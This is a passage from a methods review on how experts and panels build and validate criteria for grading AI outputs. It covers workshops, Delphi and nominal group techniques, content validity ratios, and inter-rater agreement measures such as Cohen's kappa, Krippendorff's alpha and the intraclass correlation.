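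The scientists probably overlooked the citations because checking them is tedious and they didn't expect a model to make them up. Criteria based only on free comments would therefore over-represent errors that experts notice easily. A checklist corrects for this, but it can include only known errors, and these scientists found it tiring to use. Their free comments added new kinds of error to the list, including false technical explanations. For example, the model explained that a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction and absorption as well as diffraction. The scientist who had asked pointed out that it works only by diffraction, as the name suggests.

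The model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is small and old by current standards, so we can infer little about today's best systems from its error counts. The kinds of error are more likely to remain useful, at least as things to check for.

### When comments do not fit the criteria

Critiques can also show that existing criteria are inadequate. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions in English, Hindi and Assamese about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. After consulting maternal health experts, they started with four criteria, each scored from 1 to 3: medical correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural appropriateness. When experts applied these to a first sample of answers, they often commented on problems that did not fit any of the four.

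For example, one answer to the dizzy patient might leave out the warning signs, and another might leave out the advice to drink water. An expert could give both the same score for completeness, then write in the comment box that the first is dangerous.

The team went through the comments and expanded the list to 13 criteria. The additions included flagging emergencies, admitting uncertainty, replying in the language of the question, and avoiding "spillage", meaning too much unnecessary information. Versions of the chatbot that looked up documents had a 14th criterion, whether the documents contained the information needed.

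In the longer list, by contrast, many of the criteria overlapped. An answer that ignored heavy bleeding could lose points for that one omission under completeness, emergency flagging, crisis protocol and compliance with safety guidelines. The overlap made scoring inconsistent and disagreements hard to interpret.

The team then consolidated the list into eight criteria. Six have scores, including a new one for the worst harm that could plausibly result if the user followed the answer. The other two use categories instead, and cover how the chatbot handled missing information and whether it was right to answer, refuse or send the user to a doctor. Categories suit refusals better than a scale. A chatbot that answers when it should have refused and one that refuses without suggesting where to go next might both get the worst score, but developers would need to fix them in different ways.

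Because the criteria changed, Jha and colleagues could compare the LLM judge with the experts on only three roughly matching dimensions. The judge had already scored 781 real questions with the longer list of criteria, while the experts reviewed answers with the final eight.

The revision also did not make the experts agree. Three of them rated 59 answers, with more than one expert rating some of the answers. Their agreement was 0.45 for medical correctness and 0.14 for communication quality, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Experts' comments can help a team identify which criteria to include, but experts may still apply those criteria differently.

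Experts' views also helped correct the judge. An early version agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it penalised "I don't know" and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked India-specific guidelines as wrong. The team improved it by supplying the retrieved documents and telling it to check claims against them rather than its own knowledge.

### Criteria drift

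The MATRI team changed its criteria between rounds of evaluation, and individual graders can change theirs within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They watched nine people who work with LLMs in industry use a prompt-testing tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that match those marks. In the standard task, participants had a model extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

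The criteria drifted in two ways. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one thought the model should ignore "#Nike" completely, and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The criterion seemed clear until they had to apply it to an output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

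Drift means early and late grades may follow different rules. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Anyone who uses such grades to test an LLM judge should therefore have the early outputs regraded once the criteria have settled. Otherwise the judge may seem to disagree with the expert when the expert has simply changed their mind.

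Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine criteria before they have judged outputs. This is a strong claim to base on nine people and a task about tweets. The participants were software experts with no professional standard for what counts as an entity in a tweet. A dietitian who has advised patients for twelve years should have firmer views before seeing any output.

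### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

The nutrition and maths teaching study by Szymanski and colleagues partly tests this. Its experts were five dietitians, with an average of twelve years' experience, and five maths teachers, with an average of eight. For each of three requests, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria without seeing an answer, then about fifteen minutes reading three models' answers and adding or revising criteria. Ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor did the same, as did five models.

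The table shows the average number of criteria of five kinds in nutrition. The "after" columns count only criteria that were new or revised.

| Kind of criterion | Dietitians before | Dietitians after | Lay users before | Lay users after | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
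| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The dietitians had firm views before they saw any answers. By then they had written most of their criteria about asking the user questions, such as questions about dietary history. Neither the lay users nor the models wrote any criteria of this kind. After reading answers, the dietitians mostly added criteria rather than changing or dropping them, and the additions were largely about presentation. Whether a user could understand the answer became one of their most frequent concerns only at this stage.

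They also reacted to specific errors. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling to someone who wanted to lose weight, a dietitian added a criterion that the answer should include neither. Another dietitian wanted the answer to call a sugar content "high", not "likely high", when it exceeded 20% of the recommended daily value. These criteria are hard to write in advance, because nobody can list every bad diet a model might suggest. They can also be too narrow, since a ban on two diets does nothing about a third. Researchers should therefore ask what the diets have in common before they write the final criterion.

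Lay users' criteria were more about whether an answer was usable than whether it was correct. They asked whether the food was within their budget, whether the steps were easy to follow and whether headings or bullet points would help. In maths, one wanted the answer to let the student finish the problem.

The models mostly turned the request into a checklist, which helps ensure that an answer covers everything the user asked for. After seeing the answers, they described what was already there but not what was missing or wrong. Sometimes they contradicted the experts. For example, a maths teacher thought a hint should stop after the first step, but one model added a criterion that rewarded breaking down the next steps. However, a developer could instruct a model to look for faults.

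The experts may also have copied what they saw. After reading an answer that opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added the criterion that an answer should say right away whether a product is an ideal choice. The dietitian may already have held this standard without ever needing to put it into words, or may simply have liked that feature of one answer. Szymanski and colleagues raise this question, but their data can't settle it.

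This kind of anchoring is a serious problem for an evaluation. If experts base their criteria on three answers from current models, those criteria will tend to reward what the models already do, and a better model that does something different may get a lower score.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria from the request alone and only then review outputs, slowly, looking for errors and omissions. This order seems right because it records what experts think before the outputs can influence them and still lets them react to errors. It would also help to record when each criterion was written and to show those added during review to experts who have seen different outputs. But the researchers did not test whether criteria from either stage lead to more reliable scores.

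### Inferring weights from scores

A list of criteria does not show how much each one matters to the expert. Researchers can ask, but people are not always good at describing how they weigh criteria. Researchers can instead infer the weights from the expert's scores, a method psychologists call policy capturing.

Suppose a nurse scores four replies to the dizzy patient from 0 to 10. They are identical except that some ask about missed doses and some name the warning signs. The reply with neither gets 4, the reply with only the dose question gets 5, the reply with only the warning signs gets 7, and the reply with both gets 8. This equation fits all four scores:

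score = 4 + 1 × (asks about doses) + 3 × (names warning signs)

Each feature counts as 1 if the reply has it and 0 if not. The nurse may say both features are essential, but in these scores the warning signs are worth three times as much.

Real replies differ in many ways at once, so researchers code each reply for a set of features and use regression to estimate each feature's weight. They usually choose the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. They should then check the predictions on replies they did not use for the estimate, because an equation with many features can fit a small set of scores by chance.

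The weights can still mislead. If nearly every reply with warning signs is also long, regression can't reliably separate the effect of the warnings on the nurse's scores from the effect of length. A feature that nobody coded gets no weight, but it may distort the weights of the others. The effect of one feature may also depend on whether another is present. If the reply with both features had scored 10 in the example, the dose question would have been worth three points alongside the warning signs but only one without them, which a simple sum of points could not express. The weights will also include any bias in the nurse's scores.

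### Do stated criteria match experts' scores?

If experts could fully describe how they judge, giving a model their criteria should improve its predictions of their scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals generated from patents, using six dimensions such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension and their reasoning on some examples.

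The researchers put this information into a model with AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. They counted how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert. With only the expert's background, it matched between 20% and 39% of the scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. When they also added the reasoning, the match rate was again lower than with background alone for seven experts.

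Most of the changes were small. For one expert the match fell by 2.33 percentage points, apparently a single score out of 43. The largest drop, from about 32% to 18%, is harder to dismiss. If the criteria made no difference and each match were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of the eight would move in the same direction about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong.

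Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. In their tests, the average match was 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness, which an expert can't judge without knowing what already exists. Tacit knowledge could explain this gap, but so could a small model with too little information about the market.

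The experts may also have described a more orderly process than the one they followed, since they wrote down their criteria after scoring. Or their standards may have changed between scoring and writing. When the researchers had experts score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. This comparison may include very few scores, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%. Still, if an expert's scores move this much, no written criteria could predict all of them exactly.

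A more mundane explanation is that the method was poor at using the criteria. Developers have mostly designed editing methods to change individual facts in a model, such as who holds an office, and a way of judging proposals is more complex than that. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also small. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one editing method, and they did not try the obvious alternative of putting the criteria in a capable model's prompt. Written expert material did help the LLM judges of medical reasoning that Zhou and colleagues studied, but those questions had right answers, unlike business proposals.

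The study is therefore weak evidence that experts can't put their judgment into words, but it gives stronger support for testing stated criteria before relying on them. A team could have an expert write criteria, then have a colleague or a capable LLM use them to grade outputs that the expert scores separately. If the two sets of scores differ by much more than the expert's own scores do when they score the outputs again, either the criteria are missing something or the other grader is misreading them. The team can then take the outputs with the largest differences back to the expert.

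## How do workshops and expert panels settle on shared criteria?

One nurse may think every reply to the dizzy patient should ask about missed doses, while another thinks a blood pressure reading is enough. Interviewing them separately gives researchers two lists. To get one list, researchers usually bring experts together in a workshop, ask them to vote, or do both. Discussion helps experts find and clarify criteria, but it often ends without a decision about which ones to keep. Voting methods are meant to produce that decision.

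### A two-day workshop for teachers

*Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a June 2025 summit that brought together 61 US mathematics educators to write criteria for AI classroom tools.

The organisers received 308 applications. They rated the applicants' answers for depth and openness to new ideas, then selected a group from the highest-rated applicants with a mix of grade levels, experience, regions and attitudes to AI. Fifty of those selected were classroom teachers, and the others were school leaders, instructional specialists and consultants. Few participants were strongly sceptical about AI. About 74% rated their own scepticism 1 or 2, and only three rated it 4. Selecting for openness may have contributed, though few of the applicants were very sceptical either.

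On the first morning, participants warmed up by playing a card game about their values, connecting those values to problems in their work, and sorting technologies into "AI" and "not AI". Researchers then gave short talks on how language models work. This helped people with little experience of AI join the discussion.

For the next hour, small groups each chose a classroom problem, tried to solve it with ChatGPT, and charted the criteria they found useful for judging its help. In one group, discussion made a criterion more specific. A teacher named John asked for a problem about wages in Mexico and complained that the figures were made up. Pamela pointed out that most maths problems are made up, and John explained that real wage data exist and he wanted those. Sarah suggested asking ChatGPT where its figures came from. It named some data sources, and John decided that a tool should do this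 without being asked. His complaint had become a criterion that a grader could check, something like "gives sources for real-world figures by default".

On the second morning, the organisers presented patterns in the criteria from the day before. Participants then had 10 minutes to draft a personal rubric. They discussed it with a partner, revised it, and spent 15 minutes sharing rubrics in small groups. Each criterion needed only a name and short descriptions of low and high performance.

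The researchers collected rubrics from 55 teachers, with two to six criteria each and 211 in total. The most common concern, included by 27 teachers, was whether a tool is trustworthy and open about its sources and limits. Accuracy and accessibility came next, with 26 each. Only one teacher mentioned privacy, probably because the others assumed their school districts had already dealt with it. A workshop can therefore leave out an important criterion because everyone takes it for granted.

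### What the teachers left unfinished

The researchers made the shared list by sorting 211 criteria from the teachers' personal lists into 18 categories and four broad themes. The teachers did not try to agree on one list themselves. Some of the criteria conflict: teachers wanted tools that adapt to each student but also treat all students fairly, and tools that offer a lot of control but also save time. A group that had to produce one rubric would have needed to decide which of these criteria matter more, or when.

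Demszky and colleagues describe the rubrics as starting points. They explain that they kept them short because more detailed ones would have required choosing a particular task, and they wanted a broad range of concerns. "Accurate math 100% of time" is nearly ready for a grader, but the researchers understood a single word such as "Adaptability" only because of the low and high descriptions beside it. The session left no time to grade outputs with the finished rubrics, which is when unclear wording usually shows up. Participants most often asked for more time and guidance on the rubric activity.

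The organisers' framing may have affected the results. Seeing the first day's patterns reminded teachers of criteria they might have forgotten, but it also showed them what was popular just before they wrote their own, which could explain some of the agreement about trustworthiness. Collecting a draft from each person before and after showing the patterns would reveal how much the patterns influenced their criteria. The framing may also have led teachers to overlook some uses of AI. Only six of the 211 criteria treated AI as a coach that could improve someone's teaching, and Demszky and colleagues suggest that the summit may not have helped teachers imagine that role.

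The social side of a workshop has similar risks. An instructional coach recalled a participant who was strongly against AI and, after talking with the group, moved from "negative five" to "maybe a two or three". Demszky and colleagues attribute this change to trust and curiosity. They may be right, but someone outnumbered by friendly colleagues may also soften their position to get along, and we can't tell which happened from another participant's memory of the conversation.

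### Who writes the final list?

Journalists at a one-day workshop disagreed about whether they wanted a shared list of criteria. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) invited 23 practitioners, including reporters, editors, engineers and academics, and reported the results in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*. Before the workshop, participants rated how important it was to test AI on various tasks and values. The researchers used these ratings and earlier research to choose six tasks, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency. At the workshop, groups of three or four each discussed one task or value for 90 minutes, and each person joined two groups.

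For each question, participants wrote notes alone for a few minutes before anyone spoke. This protected against dominant speakers by getting quieter people's ideas on paper first, though a confident speaker could still decide which ideas the group took seriously. The researchers did not record audio, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. The findings therefore depend on what six note-takers noticed and thought worth writing down.

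The journalists' criteria depended on the situation. They cared about length and reader engagement in summaries meant for readers, while bias and attribution to sources mattered more in summaries that reporters would use as background. By the end, some wanted one benchmark for the whole industry, but many preferred a "cookbook" that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook with three worked examples, whose prompts and models newsrooms can change.

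*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) presents final rubrics, but the researchers decided what went into them. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people, who were either blind and low-vision people in the UK or current or former residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants' expertise came from experience rather than their jobs. They looked at photographs and AI-generated images of objects such as guide canes, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether each image could represent the object to the public and why. They then listed the most important criteria.

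Blind participants' criteria included preferences as well as facts. Some braille notetakers have a QWERTY keyboard, but participants consistently wanted images to show a braille keyboard because it better represents tactile culture. A researcher who checked images only against real devices would miss this preference.

The researchers kept the five to ten features of each object that participants agreed were most essential, and left out those they disputed. For example, participants disagreed about whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was a good representation, so the rubric does not mention tape. This omission favors the participants who approved of the tape, because a grader using the rubric will accept canes that have it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating dominant views.

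They also checked the rubrics against the participants' judgments. When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand, the results matched the majority's verdict on over 80% of the workshop images. This is a weak test, as they note, because the rubrics came from judgments of those same images. The majority verdict also hides the participants' disagreement with one another on 33% of the images.

The teaching-chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues observed gave its experts draft criteria to edit. The experts revised the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with the LLM judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves. Some lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or improving the judge's instructions, though seeing the judge's explanations beside its scores helped.

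The experts may have made only small edits because they thought the draft was sound, or because they lacked the time and the means to test new wording. One expert suggested sending the criteria out in advance, which would have given them more time.

*HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, used an LLM judge to test new wordings of its criteria. The researchers had the judge explain each mark, compared its marks with their own, and reworded the criteria for how advice was delivered until agreement stopped improving. The final correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery. A wording the judge applies consistently may no longer mean what an expert intended, so experts should check the final version.

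### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique puts rules on a meeting so that everyone contributes and the group finishes with a ranked list. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, divide it into four stages. If eight nurses used it to choose criteria for replies about side effects, the meeting would go like this:

1. Each nurse silently writes down criteria.
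2. The nurses take turns reading out one criterion at a time, without debate, until they have no new ones.
3. The group asks what each criterion means and merges duplicates.
4. Each nurse privately ranks the criteria, and the facilitator combines the rankings.

A meeting usually involves 6 to 12 people and takes 45 to 120 minutes, according to *Identifying competencies required for medication prescribing for general practice residents*, which used the technique with doctors. Participants at the teachers' summit drafted individually and shared their drafts, but they did not hold a final vote and so produced no common ranking.

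The structure limits dominant speakers most in the silent and turn-taking stages. During clarification, a senior nurse can still explain why a criterion is naive, and the others will remember this when they rank. The facilitator can also change what people can vote for by merging "asks about missed doses" with "asks about other medicines". *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes the technique as less prone to groupthink than an ordinary focus group but more prone to it than the Delphi method. The survey also cites several studies that suggest the technique is less accurate and reliable than Delphi. Those comparisons concern forecasts and other judgments, so they may not apply to choosing criteria.

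### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, panel members answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a famous professor's rating looks the same as a junior colleague's.

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* links the method to the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that a varied group of people who judge independently often does better than one person. The answers are independent only in the first round, because everyone sees what the group thinks before answering again. Later rounds can improve the answers if members learn from one another, but an opinion repeated in those rounds is weaker as separate evidence.

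Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used Delphi to decide which principles an AI system for teaching should follow. Ten experts at a half-day workshop produced material that became 48 principles. A panel of 23 then rated each from 1 (not at all important) to 9 (absolutely important). A principle reached consensus if it met both of these conditions:

- At least 70% of the experts rated it 8 or 9.
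- The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings, was no more than 1.

Twenty-nine of the 48 principles met both conditions. These included all seven principles about how people learn, such as support for critical thinking and tolerance of errors, but none of the four about emotions and the senses.

In the next round, the experts saw the group's ratings and reconsidered six disputed principles, which now had clearer wording and concrete examples. Two of the six reached consensus, bringing the total to 31. Between the two rounds, 87.8% of individual ratings did not change.

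That stability suggests the experts did not simply give in to the majority. But it is weak evidence about the full list, because the panel reconsidered only six principles and only 17 of the 23 experts answered. The two late agreements are harder to interpret. The interquartile range for "Diversity as Resource" fell from 1.5 to 0, perhaps because some experts changed their minds, because the new wording was easier to accept, or because some of those who disagreed dropped out.

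Autenrieth set the conditions in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing a threshold that gives a convenient result. The threshold is still arbitrary. With 23 experts, a principle with 16 high ratings (69.6%) fails, while one with 17 passes. The rule also counts only agreement that a principle is important. If all 23 experts had rated a principle 1, their complete agreement would have counted as dissent.

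In a more useful part of the last round, experts chose between versions of a disputed principle. On emotional support, one of the 17 experts wanted AI to provide it directly, eight wanted AI to recognise stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both were important depending on the context. The original item's wording, "attending to emotional well-being", could cover either approach. Nearly all the experts could probably accept a criterion that the AI should recognise stress and involve a person when appropriate, but they would still have to agree on when that is.

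### A Delphi panel that changed its mind

Software engineers in another Delphi study changed their answers much more. For *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five professionals to rank eight pieces of Java code by how hard they were to understand. The study shows in unusual detail how a panel converges, although the code came from existing open-source projects and the study did not evaluate AI outputs.

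In the first round, each engineer described what every piece of code did, ranked the pieces and gave reasons. In the second, they saw one another's anonymised rankings and reasons, along with a list of specific disagreements. In the third, they discussed those disagreements in an anonymous online forum, where a moderator organised the topics and prompted people to take part.

Eight pieces of code make 28 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as a disagreement if at least one engineer found the first piece harder and another found the second harder. They also calculated Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no overall agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

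| Round | Pairs in disagreement (of 28) | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.93 |

(The final rankings printed in the paper seem to contain five such pairs, not four, but this makes little difference.)

Nearly half the pairs were in disagreement in the first round, yet W was already high, because one dissenting engineer is enough to put a pair in disagreement but hardly affects W. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make the same panel look either divided or united.

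Arvan and colleagues encouraged the engineers to reach consensus but did not require it. One engineer continued to rank a piece of code as easier than two other pieces when everyone else ranked it as harder, which is some evidence that members could keep a minority view. But anonymity doesn't hide how many people hold an opinion, so an engineer who sees that four colleagues disagree may still give way without being convinced.

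Readers can use the engineers' written reasons to check whether someone who changed their ranking had seen a new argument. A stronger test would be to have a similar panel rank the code three times without any feedback. If its members also converged, repeated practice would explain some of the change, and the difference between the panels would show the effect of feedback and discussion. Neither method would fully separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure.

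### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method adds research evidence and a face-to-face meeting to the ratings. RAND developed it with clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to combine scientific literature with expert opinion about health care. Fitch and colleagues (2001) set out the procedure in *The Rand/UCLA appropriateness method user's manual*.

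Panel members first read a review of the evidence. On a scale from 1 to 9, they then rate how appropriate an action is for each of many specific kinds of patient. At a meeting, each member sees their own rating beside an anonymous distribution of the others' ratings. The group discusses the differences, and everyone rates again in private.

Rating a criterion separately for specific cases works well when the criterion applies only sometimes. A panel could rate "asks about missed doses" as 9 for a patient who has just started a medicine and as 2 for a patient with a question about a bill. If the same people rated the criterion in general, they might settle on a 6, which would be wrong for both patients.

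The method does not force agreement. If the panel disagrees about an action, the method classifies it as uncertain. Otherwise, it classifies the action as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls in between. In a panel of 12, disagreement means that at least four members rate the action from 1 to 3 and at least four rate it from 7 to 9. If seven nurses rated a criterion 8 and five rated it 2, the median of 8 alone would make it appropriate, but the disagreement would make it uncertain. Unlike the rule in the education study, this rule also distinguishes a panel that agrees something is bad from a panel that is split.

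The meeting brings back some of the pressure that Delphi tries to remove, because people must defend their opinions in front of colleagues. Private ratings before and after the meeting reduce this pressure and show how far each person moved. The people who write the evidence review also influence the panel. If the review includes many studies of missed doses and none of empathy, the panel may think empathy is less important only because researchers have studied it less.

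### The content validity ratio

Lawshe's content validity ratio (CVR) turns a single vote into a number. Each expert marks a criterion as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call it essential, then:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Suppose 10 of 12 nurses say it is essential to ask about missed doses. Half of 12 is 6, so the content validity ratio (CVR) is (10 − 6) / 6 = 0.67. The ratio is 1 if everyone says "essential", 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does.

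The ratio is only a rescaled percentage, as *The doing, being, becoming, and belonging (DB3) scale* points out, so 0.67 contains the same information as "83% said essential". The method adds a minimum value that depends on panel size. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* required 0.62 with ten experts, and *Development and validation of a new scale*, a study of back pain among nurses, required 0.49 with fifteen. The minimum for twelve experts falls between these, so 0.67 passes.

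The minimum is meant to rule out agreement by chance. If 12 experts each tossed a coin to decide whether to say "essential", ten or more would say it about 2% of the time and nine or more about 7% of the time. The usual 5% cut-off therefore requires at least ten votes.

Lawshe's method checks whether more experts call a criterion essential than would be expected by chance. This is a low bar, because most criteria that reach a panel sound sensible and an expert can call all of them essential. Limiting each expert to, say, five essential criteria would make the votes more informative, though it would no longer be Lawshe's method.

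A larger panel can also lower the share of experts who must rate a criterion "essential". With ten experts, nine must do so (90%), but with fifteen, twelve are enough (80%). A team could therefore get a rejected criterion accepted by adding experts, even if the new members support it no more than the old ones did. The ratio counts "useful but not essential" and "not necessary" as the same answer, so it doesn't distinguish experts who mildly support a criterion from those who oppose it.

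### How the rule shapes the consensus

Suppose the twelve nurses vote on four criteria, and the team then applies three different rules to the same votes.

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR | More than half | CVR minimum | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs | 12 | 1.00 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Asks about missed doses | 10 | 0.67 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Asks for blood pressure readings | 8 | 0.33 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
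| Opens with sympathy | 5 | −0.17 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The team could turn the same opinions from the nurses into a final list of three criteria, two or one, and could describe any of those lists as the nurses' consensus.

Projects that write rubrics for AI settle on criteria in very different ways. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical conversations, three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion, and it stays if at least two vote to keep it. If the experts voted at random, half the criteria would pass. The project then merges overlapping criteria and revises them using the experts' comments, so the final wording may differ from what the experts voted on.

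*PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer, combines rubrics from two doctors in specialist training and keeps the criteria that only one of them wrote. This preserves rare but important concerns, though a criterion may have the support of only one doctor.

The word "consensus" is also sometimes used for very limited agreement. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) has a second clinician review each expert-written rubric, and describes this as "converting single-expert opinion into specialty consensus". The review is useful and may catch missing or badly weighted criteria. But agreement between two clinicians doesn't establish agreement across a specialty, and a reviewer who sees a finished rubric is likely to accept items they would never have written.

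*Methodological reflections to support good practice in using nominal group techniques* recommends stating clearly what will count as consensus and running a pilot meeting first. Setting the rule before the vote stops a team from choosing the rule that gives the list it prefers, though it doesn't make the rule correct. Publishing the votes and the rejected criteria also helps. Demszky and colleagues released the teachers' original criteria, so another team can group them differently or put them to a vote.

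## What does agreement between coders show, and when is it needed?

A kappa of 0.75 in a paper about criteria for AI outputs may mean that two coders gave mostly the same labels to the same sentences, that a panel mostly agreed on which criteria belong on the list, or that two graders mostly agreed on whether each reply met a criterion. Agreement can be high in one of these senses and low in another. For example, two coders might agree perfectly on which nurses asked about missed doses while doctors disagree about whether every AI reply should ask about them.

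Wang, Huang and Dragut (2026) report two kinds of agreement in *CentaurTA Studio*. CentaurTA Studio is a program in which language models help researchers code text, and an LLM judge checks the results against 30 rules. The three people who chose the rules reached a kappa of 0.78. The judge and a human expert reached 0.68 on whether 300 outputs followed the rules. Wang and colleagues call both values "substantial", but the 0.68 is the one that matters for deciding whether to trust the judge. Neither value measures whether two people would code the same text alike.

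### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of segments to which both coders gave the same label:

percent agreement = segments with the same label / all segments

Coders can also agree by luck. Two people who label sentences "yes" or "no" by tossing coins will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement beyond chance and dividing it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

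kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. The estimate of chance agreement comes from how often each coder used each label.

Suppose two coders read 100 sentences from nurses' replies and mark whether each one asks the patient something. They then read 100 opening sentences and mark whether each one acknowledges the patient's problem.

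| | Asks something | Acknowledges the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 40 | 85 |
| Both coders say no | 40 | 5 |
| Only coder A says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only coder B says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

For questions, each coder says yes to half the sentences. By chance they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and both say no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For acknowledgements, each coder says yes to 90%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

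The coders agree more often about acknowledgements but get a lower kappa, because nearly every opening has one. Two people who each said yes at random nine times out of ten would agree on about 82 of every 100 sentences.

Researchers call this the kappa paradox, though the low value reflects a real weakness. At least one coder said no to 15 of the openings, and both said no to only five of those. These coders are not much help if the team wants to find replies that lack sympathy, but they are fine if it only wants to know roughly how many replies show sympathy, since both would say 90%. A paper that prints the four counts beside the kappa lets readers judge this.

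The same 90% agreement can also go with a much higher kappa. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) sorted 70 research papers into three groups by how much they relied on qualitative methods. Two of the researchers disagreed on seven papers, and their kappa was 0.85. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about a third, as you would expect if the three labels were used about equally often.

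### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two coders and, in its basic form, treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, with missing labels and with ordered scales. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Researchers calculate the expected disagreement by pooling all the coders' labels and finding how often two labels drawn at random would differ. The pool for acknowledgements has 180 yeses and 20 noes, so two draws differ with probability 2 × (180/200) × (20/199) = 0.181. The coders differed on 10% of the sentences, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

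On an ordered scale, a 1 against a 4 is a worse disagreement than a 3 against a 4. Alpha and weighted kappa can both allow for this. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, used weighted kappa to compare human and model scores for chatbots that teachers had set up. In their version, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so on a four-point scale a one-point gap counts a ninth as much as a three-point gap. At first the human and model scores matched exactly only 77% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.81, which suggests most of the differences were small.

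For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs rated:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between graders + leftover variance)

Suppose one nurse scores four replies 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The variance between replies is 6.67, the variance between nurses is 2 and there is no other variance, so the ICC is 6.67 / 8.67 = 0.77. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences between graders and would be 1 here, because the second nurse always scores two points higher. That version is good enough for ranking models, since both nurses put the replies in the same order, but not for deciding whether a reply passes a fixed mark, since two points can change whether it passes.

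The ICC also depends on which outputs the nurses see. If one nurse scored four similar replies 5, 5, 6 and 6 and the other scored them 7, 7, 8 and 8, they would still be exactly two points apart on each reply, but the ICC would fall to 0.14. Experts who grade answers from several strong models may therefore look unreliable mainly because the answers are about equally good.

### Where the thresholds come from

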